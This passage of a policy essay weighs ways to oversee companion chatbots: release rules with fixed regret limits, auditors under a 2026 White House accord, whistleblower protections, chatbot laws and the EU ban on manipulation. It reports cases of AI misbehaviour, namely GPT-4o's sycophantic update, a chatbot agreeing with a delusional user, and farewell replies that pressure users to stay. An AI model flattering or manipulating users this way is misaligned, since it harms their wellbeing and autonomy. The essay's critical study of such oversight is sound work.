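Adding wellbeing to a score is not enough to reverse that order. Suppose a team subtracts twice the rise in regret from the rise in return visits. A version that raises return visits by three points and regret by one scores 3 − 2 = 1, and the company releases it. With this score, a large enough gain in visits will always outweigh the regret. Under a release rule, the company would first check that regret had risen by no more than a fixed limit, such as one point, and only versions that passed would compete on return visits.

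The burden of proof also matters. If a release fails only when the data show harm, a company can pass by surveying very few people. A better rule would require the company to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the share of users who regret their session has not risen by more than one percentage point. Suppose that share is 12 percent under both versions. With 2,000 answers per version, the estimated difference could be off by about two points either way, so the new version would fail. The company would need about 8,100 answers per version to pass. The incentive not to look for harm weakened Meta's research. This rule would remove much of that incentive, because a company without data could not release anything.

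OpenAI's promise to block launches over a model's personality is a step toward such a rule, but it sets no fixed limit, and the people who made it can waive it. Any single measure will also miss some harms. For example, a user with delusions may report no regret after a six-hour conversation with a chatbot that agreed with him.

### Outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: internal controls on the models, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

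On paper this is a good structure, and the board committee answers to directors instead of product managers. But the risks it names are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. They do not include manipulation or harm to users' mental health. Makers of dedicated companion apps, such as Replika, did not sign.

The companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the later date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech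 firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding," while critics they interviewed wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own procedures can approve a company whose procedures miss the main problem, as an earlier audit of Facebook shows. After a 2011 settlement, the FTC required Facebook to have outsiders assess its privacy program every two years. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Its assessment covered the two-year period in which Facebook learned that Aleksandr Kogan had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica.

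### Whistleblower protection

None of these forms works well if the company can dismiss people for carrying them out. American law has no general protection for employees who report unethical conduct, and the existing laws mostly protect those who report lawbreaking.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some AI employees who report dangers since January 2026. It covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who may report dangers arising from a "catastrophic risk," defined roughly as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A psychologist worried about a chatbot that clings to users when they say goodbye falls outside these protections because the law covers neither that job nor that kind of harm.

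An older California law, Section 1102.5 of the state's labor code, would help her more. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a law or regulation to a government agency or a manager, or who refuses to take part in a violation. If the employer punishes her within 90 days, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. So every duty in a chatbot statute also adds to what employees can safely report.

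Since 2022, New York's labor law has gone further by also protecting employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Employees must usually try to tell their employer first. The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

These laws protect someone who reports to managers or officials much more than someone who goes to the press. A 2016 federal law lets employees disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation, so a confidentiality agreement should not stop a psychologist from showing A/B test results to the FTC.

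A professional code can sometimes protect an employee directly. In 1980 New Jersey's supreme court ruled on the case of Grace Pierce, a physician who had refused to work on a children's medicine because it contained saccharin. The court accepted that dismissing someone for obeying a professional code could be unlawful, but ruled against Pierce because her reading of the Hippocratic oath was too general to count as a clear rule. In 1996 Colorado's supreme court allowed a similar claim by an accountant, whose professional rules were more specific. A psychologist dismissed for refusing to tune a chatbot to discourage users from saying goodbye would probably have a stronger claim if a professional standard specifically prohibited the practice than if she could cite only "avoid harm".

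### Chatbot laws and the EU ban on manipulation

The laws on chatbots put their duties on companies. They create work for behavioral scientists but give no particular employee power over a release.

| Law | In force in early December 2026? | Main duties | Work for behavioral scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | Yes, since 5 November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help; remind all users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person | Writing and checking the crisis protocol |
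| California's SB 243 | Yes, since 1 January 2026; annual reports start in July 2027 | Publish a suicide protocol; disclose that the chatbot is AI where users could be misled; give known minors a break reminder every three hours | Measuring suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods" |
| California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) | No; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | Assess risks to children before release; set protective defaults; undergo independent audits | Assessing the risk of severe psychological harm |
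| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Yes, since 2 February 2025; fines since August 2025 | Avoid AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause significant harm | Keeping banned techniques out of a product |

An early draft of SB 243 would have regulated engagement tuning directly. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have prohibited reward systems that foster addictive engagement. Companies would also have had to undergo regular outside audits, publish a summary of the results, and report how often their chatbots had raised the subject of suicide, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), contains none of these provisions. Companies must instead report their protocols and how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas only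 the attorney general can enforce New York's law.

Adam's Law brings back audits, but only to protect children. The law, named after Adam Raine, had OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, unless it identifies minors and keeps them out. They expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots too. According to a California Senate press release, companies would be liable for harmful outputs if they did not take reasonable measures. These outputs include excessive flattery and emotional manipulation that tends to foster reliance and isolate children from friends and family.

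"Please don't leave, I need you!" probably fits that description when sent to a 14-year-old. "I want to say one more thing" is harder to classify, because it prolongs a chat without obviously isolating anyone. Neither California law would address these replies if they went only to adults. The audit reports will stay confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), though the attorney general will publish a report starting in 2028.

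The EU ban covers adults as well. It applies to manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Under the Act's introductory recitals, the company need not have intended the harm, which matters when it chooses wording by A/B test. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

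The requirement of significant harm will exclude most farewell replies, because losing 82 seconds does not meet it. A regulator would have to show that the replies harmed people over months, perhaps through lost sleep or worsening depression, and the best evidence would be in the company's records.

### How the forms compare

The table applies the five tests to each form as it usually operates.

| Form | Sees the data | Independent of revenue | Can stop a release | Protected from retaliation | Public record |
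|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review board | Yes | No | It can stop an experiment | Only by general law | Rarely |
| Advisory council | Only what the company shows it | Partly | No | Partly; members have other jobs | Only if members speak out |
| Licensed sign-off | Yes, if the law guarantees access | Not if the company employs the signer | Yes | Weakly, unless the law bars dismissal | The signer's name, but seldom the reasons |
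| Monitoring board | Yes, often before the company's own staff | Mostly | In practice, yes | Mostly; members are outsiders | Usually after the trial |
| Release rule | Depends on what it measures | Yes, if the limit is fixed in advance | Yes, unless executives waive it | Helps staff, who can point to the rule | Only if the company publishes it |
| Auditor under the accord | Not yet clear | The company hires it | No | The company can replace it | Not required |
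| Auditor under Adam's Law | Compliance evidence | The law requires independence | No | Not yet clear | State report from 2028; audits confidential |

No form passes all five tests. The monitoring board comes closest, but it needs data on harm. It works best alongside the release rule, which would force a company to collect that data. The board then ensures that people outside the company read it.

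### Two decisions replayed

OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o went through training, fixed tests, an A/B test and hands-on checks before the launch. An internal review board could have stepped in when engineers added users' thumbs-up ratings to the training, but it probably would not have, because the change was meant to improve ChatGPT and would have qualified for Calo's fast track. OpenAI had no wellbeing council at the time, and a council that meets occasionally would be unlikely to see a single update.

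A licensed signer would have come in just before the launch, with evidence of users' enthusiasm, a few testers' doubts and no measurement of flattery. Unlike OpenAI's managers, she would have had a licence at stake, which would have given her a reason to ask for a sycophancy test. The test might have taken days. But she would also have been under pressure to sign off on a popular product by a deadline, and would have found it hard to defend a vague unease to her employer.

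A monitoring board would have done little during the A/B test, because the company was collecting ratings and return visits, and both looked good. The release rule has the strongest case here. If OpenAI had chosen flattery as a guardrail, the update would have failed however many users came back. The earlier version that OpenAI restored might have failed as well, which would have spared users months of milder flattery. An audit of this launch would have come too late, but a competent auditor could have noticed beforehand that no launch test measured sycophancy. The accord's auditors might miss this even now, because the accord lists different kinds of risks.

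With the farewell replies, the order is almost reversed. An internal review board would have a good chance of catching them before the A/B test, because their only goal is longer sessions, much like the study of moviegoers and commercials. A council would help only if the company asked it. The signer would refuse to approve the sample replies and later check the trained model's replies to people who want to leave. The monitoring board would stop the test once enough users had reported regret, and the release rule would block the winning version. Under Adam's Law, the company would also have to assess the risk to children before release, and an auditor could later check whether it had.

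All this assumes that somebody proposed the replies, which the farewell study did not establish. If they emerged from training instead, there was no experiment for a board to review or draft for a psychologist to sign. Overseers would find the replies only by examining the product's behavior, as the researchers did by saying goodbye 1,200 times. That check takes little enough work to run on every release.

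### Objections

Companies may capture their overseers by choosing, paying and replacing them. Medicine has this problem with commercial institutional review boards, which charge drug companies for reviewing their trials. Rosenfeld, who used to run one, told Coons that the board members mean well and that the problem lies with the companies that convene the boards and decide how much authority to give them.

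There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, economists worked with the regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central fund, and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, with a regulator assigning the auditors, but the accord leaves the hiring to the companies.

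Cost is a fair objection to reviewing every test, but a much weaker one to reviewing only the few that aim to change how long or how often people use a chatbot. Small companies could share a board, as many small hospitals share an IRB. Companies would lose more money from reduced engagement than from paying for reviews, though some of that loss may be temporary. Meta's analysts reported in 2022 that when Facebook sent people fewer notifications, visits fell at first but recovered after about a year. A company that depends on compulsive use would lose that engagement permanently, and no form of oversight can prevent that loss.

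Delay worries companies more, because a rival may launch first. But IFP, a think tank that wants faster medical research, argues that specialized independent IRBs are quicker and more consistent than university boards because they often see similar trials. A board that reviews chatbots every week should also become faster. OpenAI had to withdraw its update within days, so a week of testing would have been a minor delay by comparison. This argument is weaker for a company whose product causes harm nobody notices, since that company never has to roll back an update.

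Companies can also use reviews to deflect criticism, as Facebook could by pointing to PwC's clean assessment. Calo's safe harbor would make this worse if companies got it merely for having a committee. The FTC could instead protect only decisions where the committee saw all the relevant data and the company followed its advice, and could require companies to publish how many proposals the committee rejected. A committee that had never rejected a proposal would then be poor evidence of care. A company could still show its reviewers a flattering selection of data, so protecting whistleblowers among the people who prepare that data matters as much as the reviewers' independence.

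The last objection is that strict rules would drive out the people they bind. If only licensed psychologists risk punishment for writing manipulative farewells, a company can give the work to designers and data scientists, who face no such punishment and may understand less about what these messages do to a grieving person. The Pentagon made this kind of switch in 2006, from psychiatrists to psychologists. Licensed staff might also leave or turn down the job because they could lose their practices over a chatbot. Nobody has measured how often either happens in AI companies.

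In engineering, a developer cannot avoid the sealing rule by hiring unlicensed designers for a bridge, because the rule applies to the bridge itself. The industrial exemption instead depends on the type of employer, so most engineers in manufacturing never need a licence. A law like the sealing rule that required a qualified person's approval for certain changes to companion chatbots would make licensed staff more valuable to companies, which could not release those changes without them.

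That solution has drawbacks. Lawmakers would have to define which changes need approval, and companies would describe their changes to fall outside the definition. Clinical training does not teach people to read an A/B test, so a data scientist without a licence might review some decisions better. Some companies would also look for a psychologist willing to sign anything. Engineering boards call this plan stamping and discipline engineers for it, but they can do so because a seal on a drawing shows who approved what.
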